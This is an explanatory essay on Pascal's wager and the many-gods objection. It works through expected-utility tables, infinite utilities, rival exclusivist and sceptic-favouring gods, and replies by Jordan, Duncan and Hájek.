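# Pascal's Wager and the Many-Gods Objection: When Rival Hypotheses Cancel an Expected-Value Argument

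## How Pascal's wager works

Pascal's wager is an argument for believing in God, or for trying to believe, without evidence that God exists. Blaise Pascal (1623–1662), a French mathematician and religious writer, compared belief to a bet. Someone who bets on God stakes something finite, the pleasures of one earthly life, and could win an eternity of happiness. Pascal held that because the prize is infinite, the bet is worth making if there is any chance of winning, however small.

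According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, critics have generally regarded the many-gods objection as the most important reply to the wager. The objection is that other hypotheses attach equally large stakes to different or opposite choices, so the wager does not single out one choice. The argument and the reply also appear outside religion, in disputes over climate policy and in a puzzle about a mugger who promises his victim fantastic rewards. In both cases, a small chance of an enormous outcome threatens to outweigh everything else, and critics answer that some rival possibility cancels it. How good that answer is depends on the details of the calculation, which are easiest to see in Pascal's own case.

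### The text and its readers

The wager, headed "Infinite—nothing", takes up three or four pages of Pascal's *Pensées* ("Thoughts"), a collection of notes for a defence of Christianity against non-believers. Pascal died before finishing the book, and the notes first appeared in print in 1670. He wrote the wager on both sides of two sheets of paper, in all directions and with many corrections and afterthoughts, which helps to explain why scholars still disagree about some of its sentences.

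Several commentators believe that Pascal was writing for readers who wanted a virtuous and happy life and saw no need of God for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blaise Pascal (1623–1662)* names two examples from his own circle: the Chevalier de Méré, a soldier and gambler, and Damien Mitton, a man famous for his charm. Méré had asked Pascal how players should divide the stakes when they break off a game of chance before anyone has won, and in the summer of 1654 Pascal exchanged letters on such questions with the mathematician Pierre de Fermat. Pascal uses the vocabulary of those letters throughout the wager.

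Pascal turns to a bet because he thinks argument cannot settle whether God exists. God, if there is one, has neither parts nor limits, so finite human beings have nothing in common with God from which to work out what God is or whether God exists. "Reason can decide nothing here," Pascal writes, and he pictures a coin coming down heads or tails at the far end of an infinite distance. The fragment is a dialogue, and an unbeliever answers that the sensible course is not to bet at all. Pascal replies that "you must wager". Anyone alive has to live either as a believer or not, and a person who puts off the decision is meanwhile not living as a believer.

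The wager therefore supplies a rule of action, not a proof of God. Thirouin (1994), in *Propositions sur le « Pari » de Pascal*, insists that the argument begins where Pascal has given up on proof, and that it does not try to estimate how likely God's existence is. It is less clear which action the rule requires. The unbeliever protests that he cannot believe at will, and Pascal advises him to do as other converts have done, taking holy water and having masses said until belief comes. So "wagering for God" covers both believing in God and taking steps meant to lead to belief.

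### Expected utility

The modern form of the argument uses expected utility, the standard measure of how good an option is when its outcome is uncertain. A utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome. To find the expected utility of an option, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the products. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, give the example of a bet on a fair coin. Heads pays $10, tails costs $1, and declining the bet costs nothing. For someone who cares only about the money, and values each dollar the same, the sums are:

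- Take the bet: (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 5 − 0.5 = 4.5
- Decline the bet: (0.5 × 0) + (0.5 × 0) = 0

Since 4.5 is more than 0, the person should take the bet.

If the coin is instead biased and lands heads with probability p, the expected utility of betting is 10p − (1 − p), or 11p − 1, so the bet is worth taking only if p is greater than 1/11. A bigger prize lowers this threshold. If heads pays $999,999, the bet is worth taking at any probability above one in a million. But as long as the prize is finite and the bet costs something, some probabilities are too small to justify it.

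Pascal had a version of this rule. In a fair game, he writes, the sure stake should stand to the uncertain gain as the chances of winning stand to the chances of losing. For example, a ticket that pays $12 with probability 1/4 has a fair price of $3, because the buyer then risks $3 to gain a further $9, and 3 is to 9 as one chance of winning is to three of losing. Multiplying $12 by 1/4 gives the same price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager* derive the general formula from Pascal's sentence. Thirouin is wary of such translations because, in his view, Pascal never stated the idea of a probability as a ratio of favourable cases to possible ones, and readers who rewrite the fragment in modern equations have often misread it. His warning is fair as history, but philosophers have argued mostly about the modern version, which is the one the many-gods objection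 attacks.

### The argument in three premises

Hájek and Jackson set the argument out as follows.

1. God exists or does not exist, and a person can wager for God or against. The utilities of the four outcomes are those in the table, where f₁, f₂ and f₃ stand for finite numbers.
2. Rationality requires a person to give God's existence a positive probability, p.
3. Rationality requires a person to choose the option with the greatest expected utility, if there is one.

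| | God exists (probability p) | God does not exist (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

The conclusion that rationality requires wagering for God then takes five steps:

1. The expected utility of wagering for God is (p × ∞) + ((1 − p) × f₁).
2. Because p is positive, p × ∞ = ∞.
3. The other product, (1 − p) × f₁, is finite, and adding a finite number to ∞ leaves ∞. So wagering for God has infinite expected utility.
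4. The expected utility of wagering against God is (p × f₂) + ((1 − p) × f₃), which is finite, since both products are.
5. Infinity exceeds every finite number, so wagering for God has the greater expected utility, and premise 3 requires it.

The finite entries hardly affect the result. A worldly life may well be more enjoyable than a pious one if there is no God, which would make f₃ larger than f₁, but the result would be the same. Readers disagree about f₂, the fate of an unbeliever if God exists. Some take it to be hell and write −∞. Pascal's remark that God's justice to the outcast is "less vast" than his mercy to the elect suggests a finite value, and −∞ would only widen the gap between the two rows. Setting f₂ to +∞, however, undermines the argument. Nicholas Rescher considered a forgiving God who gives infinite happiness even to those who bet against him. Both rows then have infinite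 expected utility, so the rule of choosing the greatest doesn't favor either.

The same pages also contain arguments that do not rest on expected utility. Pascal first claims that a person who bets on God gains everything if he wins and loses nothing if he loses. If that were right, betting on God would dominate betting against: it would turn out better if God exists and no worse if God does not, so there would be no need to calculate expected values. The unbeliever objects that he may be staking too much, since he would give up a life of worldly pleasure. Near the end of the fragment, Pascal makes a stronger claim, that the believer will be honest, grateful and generous and so will gain even in this life. This would settle the question without an infinite prize, but unlike the argument that uses one, it depends on a factual claim about whose earthly lives go better, which a reader like Mitton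 had no reason to accept.

In between, Pascal tries an argument from even odds. If the chances of winning and losing are equal, staking one life to win two is a fair game, and staking one to win three is a good one, since half of three is more than one. Ian Hacking, a historian of probability, called the assumption of even odds "a monstrous premiss". Pascal seems to get it from the claim that reason cannot decide, which amounts to using the principle of indifference, the rule that hypotheses should receive equal probability when the evidence gives no reason to choose between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this rule gives bad results when applied carelessly. A lottery ticket either wins or does not, but nobody concludes that its probability of winning is 1/2. Having no evidence about a question also differs from having balanced evidence, and only balanced evidence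 clearly supports even odds. Pascal's carelessness here does not matter once the prize is infinite, because he no longer needs the figure of 1/2.

### The arithmetic of infinity

The calculation treats ∞ as a value that a person can multiply and add, under these rules:

- p × ∞ = ∞ for any positive probability p.
- ∞ + r = ∞ for any finite number r, positive or negative.
- 0 × ∞ = 0.
- ∞ − ∞ has no value.

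Pascal states a case of the addition rule: "Unity joined to infinity adds nothing to it". This suits his theology, in which salvation is the best possible thing, so no extra pleasure could improve it. The addition rule also explains why mathematicians leave ∞ − ∞ undefined. Subtracting ∞ from both sides of ∞ + 1 = ∞ would give 1 = 0, and doing the same to ∞ + 5 = ∞ would give 5 = 0, so no single answer is consistent with all such equations. An option that carries both a chance of infinite gain and a chance of infinite loss therefore has no expected utility, not even zero. Pascal's own table doesn't require the subtraction, because only one of its entries is infinite.

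The wager gets its strength from the multiplication rule. In the coin bet, a small enough probability could always defeat a finite prize. Here it cannot. A reader who thinks God's existence as likely as not gets ∞ for the top row, a reader who puts it at one in a million gets ∞, and so does one who puts it at one in a trillion trillion. The size of the probability drops out. Pascal can therefore address almost everyone at once, from the wavering Catholic to the confirmed sceptic, without first persuading any of them that God is likely. (The rule has an awkward side as well. Tossing a coin to decide whether to wager for God also has infinite expected utility.)

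Thirouin finds the same point in the French phrase *cela ôte tout parti*, which has been translated as "It is all divided", a phrase close to meaningless in English. *Parti* was Pascal's term for the solution to Méré's problem. It is the sum a player could take for leaving an unfinished game and be as well off as if he had played on. A player with one chance in four of winning $12 could leave with $3. Pascal's phrase means that an infinite prize removes any such settlement, because no finite sum would be enough, and so the only reasonable course is to keep playing.

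Pascal says the argument holds where there is "a chance of gain against a finite number of chances of loss". If there were infinitely many chances of loss to one of gain, the probability of winning would be infinitesimal, meaning greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Multiplying the infinite prize by a probability of 1/∞, if such a thing makes sense, might give only a finite expected value, and then the pleasures of a worldly life would count again. So "positive" in the second premise means an ordinary positive number, however small.

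### Probability zero

An infinite reward gives wagering for God infinite expected utility only if the probability that God exists is greater than zero. If someone assigns God's existence zero probability, the expected utility of wagering for God is (0 × ∞) + (1 × f₁) = f₁, and that of wagering against God is f₃. The premises don't imply that f₁ is larger, so the argument gives this person no reason to wager for God. A defence of the second premise therefore has to show that assigning zero probability is irrational.

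The usual defence appeals to regularity, the requirement that only impossible propositions receive probability zero. If God's existence is possible, then under regularity it must have a positive probability, which is all Pascal needs. A strict atheist can reply that God's existence is impossible, for instance because the idea of an all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good being contains a contradiction. Alternatively, the atheist can reject regularity and hold that rationality requires only that a person's probabilities be coherent, which they can be if God's existence has probability zero and God's nonexistence has probability one.

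Hájek and Jackson doubt that the argument from impossibility supports total certainty. They give the example of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. The conjecture is either necessarily true or necessarily false, but someone who has only thought about it for a while should not be completely sure which. Similarly, an atheist who believes he has found a contradiction in the idea of God should not be completely sure he is right, since he may have made a mistake.

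Critics of regularity have a strong example. A radium atom could decay at exactly noon, yet the probability that it does is zero, because standard probability theory cannot give a positive probability to each of the uncountably many instants at which it might decay. Zero probability therefore does not always mean impossibility, and regularity has exceptions. The example does much less to justify an atheist in giving God's existence zero probability. Noon is one of a continuum of similar possible instants, while "God exists" has only one alternative in Pascal's table, so the atheist would need some other reason for the zero.

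A more troubling challenge to the second premise comes from Pascal's own text. If reason can decide nothing, as he says, perhaps a person should not assign any probability to God's existence. People give a fair coin a probability of 1/2 because they know a good deal about fair coins, but they know nothing about the coin Pascal imagines being tossed at the end of an infinite distance. Without a value for p, the top row of the table has no expected utility and the calculation cannot start.

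A milder proposal is to use an imprecise probability, which is a range rather than a single number. Most people would struggle to name an exact probability that their neighbour has a can of tuna in the pantry, and God's existence is surely no easier. Alan Hájek has argued that the wager fails if the range may include zero. Susanna Rinard replied that, if God's existence is neither necessary nor impossible, a range that includes zero is irrational for the same reason that assigning zero itself is. If she is right, using a range doesn't defeat the wager, because every probability in the range gives an infinite expected value. The dispute therefore depends on regularity, and a reader who found that requirement plausible for single numbers has little reason to drop it for ranges.

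### Salvation, one dollar and nothing

The infinite entry in the table has its own problem, which comes from the theory behind the third premise, that one should maximise expected utility. The standard justification for this rule, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, derives it from a few axioms about reasonable preferences. A person whose preferences obey the axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility. One of the axioms, continuity, requires that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, there is some gamble between A and C that they like exactly as much as having B for certain.

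Hájek and Jackson ask the reader to imagine a gamble between salvation and nothing, with a dial that sets the probability of salvation. If salvation had a finite value, say that of a million dollars, setting the dial to one in a million would make the gamble worth exactly one dollar. If salvation has infinite value, the gamble is worth more than a dollar at every positive probability, however small, and worth nothing at zero. No setting makes it worth exactly one dollar, so continuity fails.

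Thirouin's missing *parti* meant that no finite sum was a fair exchange for the gamble. The same problem appears here in reverse, since no gamble is a fair exchange for the finite sum. The point Pascal offered as decisive violates an axiom of modern decision theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly describes the first premise as being in tension with the third, because the argument relies on the rule of maximising expected utility but includes in its decision table a value that the rule's usual foundations exclude.

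Defenders of the wager can drop the continuity axiom. Hájek has argued that rationality does not require continuity, and it is not obvious why it should. Someone who refuses to trade any chance of salvation for a dollar may be strange, but does not seem to be making a mistake in reasoning. *Pascal's Wager*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, explains that assigning salvation infinite utility relative to a dollar means being willing to give up the dollar for any positive chance of salvation. A consistent decision theory without the continuity axiom can represent that preference.

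This reading has a considerable drawback, as the same article acknowledges. Anyone who accepts the table already has preferences that require the wager. The calculation shows those preferences but cannot make Méré adopt them, and he may reply that he has no such attitude to salvation or to anything else.

Another common defence of maximising expected value does not help Pascal either. Over a long run of similar bets, a gambler's average winnings tend towards the expected value, so whoever maximises it does best in the end. But the strongest version of this result assumes that the expected value is finite, and a person makes Pascal's bet only once.

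Maximising expected value also has odd results in infinite cases unrelated to God. In the St Petersburg game, a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, and it doubles with each additional toss. Every possible length of game adds one dollar to the expected value (1/2 × 2, 1/4 × 4, 1/8 × 8, and so on), so the total is infinite. According to Hájek and Jackson, most people would not pay more than $20 to play. Most people may be wrong, but the case makes it hard to treat the maximising rule as beyond question when infinities are involved. A defender of the wager has to find the rule convincing there without the support it has for ordinary bets.

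### Only two states of the world

Someone who raises the many-gods objection can accept all of this, including the infinite prize, because the objection is to the layout of the table. Its two columns, "God exists" and "God does not exist", logically cover every possibility. But Pascal means a particular God, the God of the Catholic Church, who rewards those who believe in him. The "God does not exist" column therefore has to include every other way the world might be, and the table assigns all of them together a single finite number in each row.

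That is a substantial assumption, and it can fail even without a second god. People might be reborn forever even if Pascal's God does not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the utilities of those endless lives might add up to ∞ or to −∞. If they add up to ∞ whatever a person believes, both rows of the table have infinite expected utility and wagering for God loses its advantage. If they add up to −∞, the row for wagering for God combines an infinite gain in one state with an infinite loss in another, so its expected utility is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. The five-step derivation works only if f₁ and f₃ are finite, which requires that no possibility in the "God does not exist" column, including another god, brings an infinite reward or punishment.

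## Rival religions and the god who rewards doubters

Denis Diderot, the French philosopher who edited the *Encyclopédie*, was one of the first people to raise the many-gods objection. He summarizes Pascal as arguing that if your religion is false, you risk nothing by believing it true, and if it is true, you risk everything by believing it false. Diderot replies that an imam can say just as much as Pascal. The remark is number 59 in his *Addition aux Pensées philosophiques* (1770), the sequel to a 1746 book that the Parlement of Paris had ordered burned. Diderot kept the sequel to himself, but his disciple Jacques-André Naigeon printed it anonymously in a Dutch collection a century after Pascal's *Pensées* appeared, and restored the text from the manuscript in 1798.

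Diderot's summary covers only Pascal's opening argument, which relies on dominance. The example of the imam answers that argument very well. A Christian whose religion is false risks nothing only if no other religion is true. If Islam is true and its God turns Christians away, the Christian loses everything, so neither faith dominates the other. We need a calculation to tell whether the example also defeats the expected-utility version of the wager.

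### Two exclusivist gods

Craig Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, turns Diderot's remark into a decision table. He replaces the single column "God exists" with columns for two exclusivist gods, who save only people with certain beliefs. One saves only Christians, and the other saves only Muslims. Neither sends anyone to hell, and the people they do not save cease to exist. In the table, c, m and n are probabilities, and "finite" stands for a finite number that may differ from cell to cell.

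| | Christian-favouring god (c) | Muslim-favouring god (m) | No god (n) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christianity | ∞ | finite | finite | ∞ |
| Islam | finite | ∞ | finite | ∞ |
| Unbelief | finite | finite | finite | finite |

The expected utilities of Christianity, (c × ∞) plus two finite products, and Islam, (m × ∞) plus two finite products, are both ∞. If someone gives the Christian-favouring god a probability (c) of one in ten and the Muslim-favouring god a probability (m) of one in a million, the two religions still tie, because a millionth of ∞ is ∞. Pascal relied on the same multiplication rule to ignore the size of the probability, so he cannot use expected utility to rank his own religion above the other.

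Duncan keeps the table small by using one Christian-favouring god who saves Christians of every kind, including those who think that God saves all good people whatever they believe. A god who saves only Catholics would need another column, as would one who saves only Baptists, and nobody knows how many columns a complete table would need.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets two conditions for including a rival in the table. First, the rival must offer an infinite reward. Gods who offer less, as Kali and Odin seem to, drop out of the comparison. Second, the rivals' conditions for salvation must exclude one another. If God has a favourite number but saves people who are wrong about it, not knowing the number does no harm. Likewise, if some belief shared by Christians and Muslims were enough for salvation, the choice between the two religions would not matter.

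Pascal argues against other religions elsewhere in the *Pensées*. He sees many religions that contradict one another, so all but one must be false. Each demands belief on its own authority and threatens those who refuse, but Pascal does not find this a reason to believe, since anyone can say the same or call himself a prophet. He thinks Christianity differs because its prophecies have come true. He also imagines unbelievers pointing out that the Turks have ceremonies, prophets, saints and monks just as Christians do. He replies that this will satisfy a person who cares little about the truth, but a person who wants it with all his heart has to look into the details. In another note he finds the pagan religions too concerned with outward practice for educated people and a purely intellectual religion useless to everyone else, while Christianity suits both.

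These arguments about evidence make very little difference in Duncan's table. Even if the prophecies make Christianity a thousand times more probable than Islam, both rows still have an expected value of ∞. The evidence would help only if it reduced the probability of every rival to zero, or if decision theory had a further rule for choosing between infinite prospects. Pascal's remark that anyone can threaten unbelievers is also very close to Diderot's, but Pascal made it against other religions and did not apply it to his own wager.

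### The ecumenical reply

The unbeliever still does worst in the two-gods table, because the row for unbelief is the only one that stays finite. Jeff Jordan, a longtime defender of the wager, based a reply to the many-gods objection on this, which the Stanford Encyclopedia calls "ecumenical". It compares the person facing the table to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equal piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. The donkey would do better to eat from either pile. Likewise, a person who cannot tell which religion to choose should pick one and hope.

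If the reply works, rationality requires Pascal's friend Méré to give up unbelief, but not to become a Catholic. Pascal's practical advice does not narrow the choice either. Leslie Stephen, an English critic and historian of ideas, observed in *Studies of a Biographer* (1898) that pagans as well as Catholics used holy water, and that a Hindu ascetic can talk himself into his beliefs just as a Christian monk can.

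An unbeliever might try to match the infinite reward by adding a god who saves everyone. (Rescher's forgiving God is similar.) Unbelief then has infinite expected utility as well, since it wins an infinite reward if this generous god exists. Duncan thinks the believer still has a good answer. Suppose the probabilities are 2% for the Christian-favouring god, 1% for the Muslim-favouring god and 5% for the generous one. The chances of salvation are then:

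- Christianity: 2% + 5% = 7%
- Islam: 1% + 5% = 6%
- Unbelief: 5%

As long as both exclusivist gods have some probability, unbelief always offers the lowest chance of salvation, because any god who saves the unbeliever also saves the believers. But all three options have infinite expected utility, so the believer needs an extra principle to show that a better chance of salvation makes a better bet. Still, it would be strange to deny that the better chance counts for something, and an unbeliever who relies on the generous god has to deny it.

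The same difficulty affects a suggestion in the Stanford Encyclopedia that the infinite reward could come from machines rather than a god. The machines would give supreme pleasure to people regardless of their beliefs. This possibility gives unbelief infinite expected utility, but the machines benefit believers equally. The unbeliever needs a possibility in which only unbelievers get the reward.

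### The sceptic-favouring god

The idea that God might prefer doubters is older than its use against Pascal. Diderot's *Addition* opens with the claim that religious doubts are good works when they come from a man who humbly admits his ignorance and fears displeasing God by misusing his reason. In the *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion* (1779), David Hume writes that if God were inclined to take offence at human follies, only philosophical sceptics would deserve his indulgence, because they try not to judge matters that are beyond them. Neither passage is about the wager.

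Jordan, whom Duncan follows here, traces the first use of such a god against Pascal to Stephen, whose chapter on Pascal began as a lecture to the West London Ethical Society in May 1897. Stephen imagines a piece of bread that might be poisoned. If another piece is beyond suspicion, the smallest chance of poison is a conclusive reason not to eat the first, but no reason to believe that it is poisoned. In the same way, Stephen argues, a slight chance of damnation may be a good reason to avoid certain conduct, but it cannot justify being certain that God exists, and a person who works himself up to that certainty is deceiving himself. Stephen adds that if God has not supplied the evidence, he may be angry with people who manufacture beliefs without it, even belief in him. Pascal assumed that God wants people to believe even without evidence, and Stephen asks what the chance is that God acts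 on this principle "and not on the opposite principle".

This god is a particular danger to people who take Pascal's advice, because having masses said in order to acquire a belief is the kind of self-deception he would punish. He might not punish a Christian who came to believe in some other way. Stephen says only that God may damn the self-deceiver. Unbelief earns an infinite reward only if the same god also saves people who refused to deceive themselves. Michael Martin's "perverse master" (1983) punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who do not, though Martin gives him no motive. Duncan lists J. L. Mackie, Graham Oppy and Simon Blackburn among the other philosophers who have used such a god against the wager.

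Duncan's sceptic-favouring god saves people who believe in no god and annihilates everyone else. With probability s for this god, the table becomes:

| | Christian-favouring god (c) | Muslim-favouring god (m) | Sceptic-favouring god (s) | No god (n) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christianity | ∞ | finite | finite | finite | ∞ |
| Islam | finite | ∞ | finite | finite | ∞ |
| Unbelief | finite | finite | ∞ | finite | ∞ |

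Unbelief now has the expected utility (s × ∞) plus three finite products, which is ∞. This result only requires the unbeliever to give the sceptic-favouring god a probability above zero, even one in a trillion, which he can do without believing that the god exists. Regularity requires a nonzero probability from anyone who finds no contradiction in the idea of such a god.

In this table, believers also lose the advantage they had when the extra god saved everyone. Each option now wins in exactly one column, so we have to compare c, m and s to tell which offers the best chance of salvation. Jordan's ecumenical reply fails for the same reason, since continuing not to believe now also offers a chance of salvation.

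### Heaven and hell in the same row

In the tables so far, people who choose wrongly miss an infinite reward but suffer no infinite loss. Writing −∞ for damnation only strengthened the case for wagering in the original table. Its effect is quite different when the rival gods punish people too:

| | Christian-favouring god (c) | Muslim-favouring god (m) | Sceptic-favouring god (s) | No god (n) | Expected utility |
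|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christianity | ∞ | −∞ | −∞ | finite | undefined |
| Islam | −∞ | ∞ | −∞ | finite | undefined |
| Unbelief | −∞ | −∞ | ∞ | finite | undefined |

The sum for Christianity is (c × ∞) + (m × −∞) + (s × −∞), plus a finite product. This reduces to ∞ − ∞, which has no value, and the same happens in the other two rows. Unequal probabilities don't fix the problem. If the Christian-favouring god has a probability of one in ten and each of the others one in a million, a Christian seems far more likely to end up in heaven than in hell. But a tenth of ∞ is ∞ and a millionth of −∞ is −∞, so the sum is still ∞ − ∞.

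Hell also weakens the ecumenical reply, even without the sceptic-favouring god. With only the two religious gods, Christianity and Islam each have an undefined expected utility, while unbelief has an expected utility of −∞. Maximising expected utility therefore does not rank unbelief below the other two, because an undefined expected utility cannot be greater than −∞. Most people would still say that unbelief is plainly the worst of the three, since it offers a chance of hell and none of heaven, and they may well be right.

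Pascal was uneasy about threats. In another of his notes, he writes that trying to put religion into people's minds and hearts by force and threats puts terror there. Since he also seems to have thought of damnation as a finite loss, the table with annihilation may be closer to what he had in mind.

The number of possible gods can be a problem for the wager even if none of them punishes anyone. Suppose there are infinitely many, and reason favours none over the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that treating them all alike would then mean giving each an infinitesimal probability. Oppy argues in *Infinity in Pascal's Wager* that multiplying an infinitesimal probability by an infinite utility gives an undefined result, so wagering for Pascal's God would have an undefined expected utility before any rival is counted. Pascal can deny that all the gods deserve equal probability, but he then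 needs evidence that favours some of them.

### Why neither result is cancellation

The wager fails in two different ways in the tables above, and neither needs the gods to be equally probable. In the three-gods table, three of the options tie at an expected utility of ∞, so none has the greatest. With hell added, the same options have undefined sums, so there are no expected utilities to compare. In neither case do the rival gods "cancel out", as people often say they do.

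Cancellation in the strict sense needs equal and opposite stakes with equal probabilities. For example, suppose a bet costs $5 to enter and offers one chance in a thousand of winning $1,000,000 and one chance in a thousand of losing the same amount. For someone who cares only about the money, the expected utility is:

1,000 − 1,000 − 5 = −5

The two large stakes cancel in expectation, leaving only the entry fee, so the person should decline. If the chance of winning rises to two in a thousand, the sum is 2,000 − 1,000 − 5 = 995 and the person should accept. A small difference between the probabilities is therefore enough to prevent cancellation. By contrast, a tie between infinite values remains a tie as long as the probabilities stay above zero, and an undefined sum likewise remains undefined.

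The results also differ in whether finite pleasures can settle the choice. If the infinite stakes really cancelled, Méré could compare a worldly life with a pious one and choose the more enjoyable. In a tie, adding the pleasures of a worldly life to ∞ still gives ∞, so the tie remains. If the sum is undefined, adding those pleasures leaves it undefined. In both of these cases, Méré loses Pascal's reason for becoming a Christian without gaining a reason to remain an unbeliever. He can say at most that neither choice is irrational by the standard of expected utility.

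### The ambitious objection

Duncan calls a version of the many-gods objection "ambitious" if it holds that a sceptic-favouring god defeats the wager as long as that god's probability is not zero. Pascal claimed that belief is required however improbable God is, and the critic uses the same multiplication rule to claim that unbelief is just as good however improbable the rival god is.

Rivals are easy to find when the standard is so low. A critic can even put Odin back into the table by imagining that he offers eternal bliss and assigning this Odin a probability of one in a trillion. Oppy classifies possible gods by the wagers they reward. Four of the kinds below come from his statement of the objection, and he adds jealous and indifferent gods in discussing Paul Bartha's defence of the wager.

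| Kind of god | Whom the god rewards |
|---|---|
| Very nice | Everyone |
| Nice | Those who wager for this god, and those who wager for some other gods |
| Jealous | All those who wager for this god, and nobody else |
| Very perverse | Everyone except those who wager for this god |
| Perverse | Those who wager for some other gods, and never those who wager for this one |
| Indifferent | Nobody |

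Pascal's God is jealous in this sense, as are the Christian-favouring and Muslim-favouring gods. Among the other kinds, an indifferent god offers no infinite reward and so makes no difference to the wager. A very nice god gives every option the same prize, with the drawback for unbelievers already described. A very perverse god is less of a threat to Christians than the name suggests, because a Christian who wagers for Pascal's God has not wagered for the perverse one and so receives its reward. The sceptic-favouring god is closest to the perverse kind, but the people it saves have wagered for no god at all.

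The rivals can also be different theologies about the same God, which is how Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober put the objection. Someone may be sure which God is in question but unsure what that God wants. If there is any chance that a "deviant" theology is true, and God damns theists and gives atheists eternal happiness, then atheism also has infinite expected utility. This version is harder to dismiss as mythology. Pascal holds that human beings cannot work out what God is, so it would be odd if they knew God's terms for salvation.

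Jordan, in *Pascal's wager revisited* (1998), replies that a person may give the deviant theology probability zero. For this purpose he rejects regularity, the rule that anything logically possible must have a probability above zero. He says it is logically possible that Jones had no parents, but Jones would be unreasonable to give that any probability. He thinks the same of a "cooked-up theology" that has only bare possibility in its favour. Assigning zero exposes a person to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss. Jordan accepts this risk because only a bookmaker who knew almost everything could exploit it.

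A more serious problem is that the reply gives up regularity, the usual defence of Pascal's second premise. If Jordan can assign zero probability to a god for whom he sees no evidence, a convinced atheist can do the same to Pascal's God, and the wager then gives the atheist no reason to believe. Jordan therefore needs some evidence for the Christian God and none for the rival. Duncan argues that a person who has any evidence for a hypothesis must give it a probability above zero. Stephen seems to provide such evidence for the rival, because he gives a reason why a just God might object to manufactured belief, and even a weak reason is enough. Whether his reason makes the sceptic-favouring god as probable as the Christian one is a separate question, which the ambitious objection avoids.

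Jordan's other reply is that the wager addresses only people for whom belief in God is a "live hypothesis", one they could adopt without extensive changes to the rest of their beliefs. Most people could not become Druids on those terms, and Jordan thinks that few could adopt the deviant theology. He argues that if two alternatives have about equal prudential support, a person should choose the one that requires less revision. This is sensible advice for ordinary choices, but in the wager the effort of revising one's beliefs is finite, so it cannot break the tie any more than Méré's pleasures could. What counts as live also depends on where a person grew up. Diderot writes in his *Addition* that childhood education keeps a Muslim from baptism and a Christian from circumcision. An imam whose listeners grew up as Muslims could use Jordan's reply as easily as Pascal's wager.

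The same 1998 article gives a stronger reason to distrust the ambitious objection. Jordan considers someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. If there is even a remote chance that opening one brings an infinite loss, carrying it has an expected utility of −∞. If there is also a remote chance that getting caught in the rain without one brings an infinite loss, leaving it at home has an expected utility of −∞ too. The two options tie whatever the weather forecast, and the same argument applies to any other decision. A critic who relies on bare possibilities and infinite stakes to excuse unbelief therefore can't choose between any two options. Jordan advises defenders of the wager to give up infinite utility and use a finite version.

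## Two lottery tickets for an infinite prize

Jordan's umbrella example needs infinite losses on both sides. Duncan finds the same trouble in a simpler case, where nobody can lose anything. A person may choose one of two lottery tickets as a gift. In each lottery, someone draws a ball from an urn that holds a million balls, one white and the rest black. The ticket called SAFE BET wins if the ball is black, and the ticket called LONG SHOT wins if it is white. If the prize is a million dollars, SAFE BET is obviously the one to take. If the prize is a trillion units of happiness, the choice is clearer still. But if the prize is infinite, the expected utilities are:

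- SAFE BET: (0.999999 × ∞) + (0.000001 × 0) = ∞
- LONG SHOT: (0.000001 × ∞) + (0.999999 × 0) = ∞

So the rule of maximising expected utility favours neither ticket, although one almost always wins and the other almost always loses. In *Common objections to Pascal's wager*, Amanda Askell imagines a similar choice between two doors at the gates of heaven. Door A leads straight in, while door B gives a one-in-a-billion chance of getting in and otherwise leads to annihilation. Anyone with even a slight preference for door A thinks that probabilities still matter when the prize is infinite.

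The ambitious objection assumes that the gods' probabilities don't matter. Suppose someone gives the Christian-favouring god a probability of one in ten and the sceptic-favouring god a probability of one in a trillion. Because Christianity and unbelief tie in the three-gods table, the critic concludes that unbelief is just as rational. But Christianity gives this person a hundred billion times the chance of salvation that unbelief does. If that makes no difference, LONG SHOT is as good a ticket as SAFE BET. Duncan expects that any method that ranks SAFE BET above LONG SHOT will also take the gods' probabilities into account, so a critic can't defend unbelief merely by pointing out that a sceptic-favouring god is possible.

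The example doesn't show that Pascal is right, though. He needs the rule p × ∞ = ∞ so that even a tiny chance of salvation beats a pleasant life, but the same rule makes a tiny chance as good as a large one. This is a problem for the wager even if there is only one god to consider.

### Tossing a coin for God

Suppose Méré tosses a fair coin, and will wager for God if it lands heads and against God if it lands tails. With the symbols from Pascal's table, the expected utility of tossing the coin is:

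(½ × ∞) + (½ × (pf₂ + (1 − p)f₃)) = ∞

Tossing the coin has the same expected utility as wagering for God outright. If Méré instead buys a ticket in a million-ticket lottery and resolves to wager for God only if it wins, his expected utility is (1/1,000,000 × ∞) plus a finite number, which is still ∞. Decision theorists call such plans mixed strategies because they mix two simple options with fixed probabilities. Richard Jeffrey noticed in 1983 that a 1% chance of heaven is as good as a 99% chance, and Antony Duff used the point against Pascal in 1986. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, concluded that the wager is invalid because someone can accept all three premises and still not have to wager for God, since other plans have the same expected utility.

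One might reply that Pascal's table has too few rows, which would make his first premise false but leave the argument valid. Hájek answers that decision theorists normally list only the simple options and take the mixtures for granted, since the table already fixes their expected utilities. He adds that it hardly matters whether the argument is invalid or has a false premise, because it fails either way. Another reply is that if the coin lands tails, Méré is back where he started and should run Pascal's argument again. Hájek thinks this understates the problem, because after tails Méré still has infinite expected utility whatever he does next, so he has no reason to reconsider.

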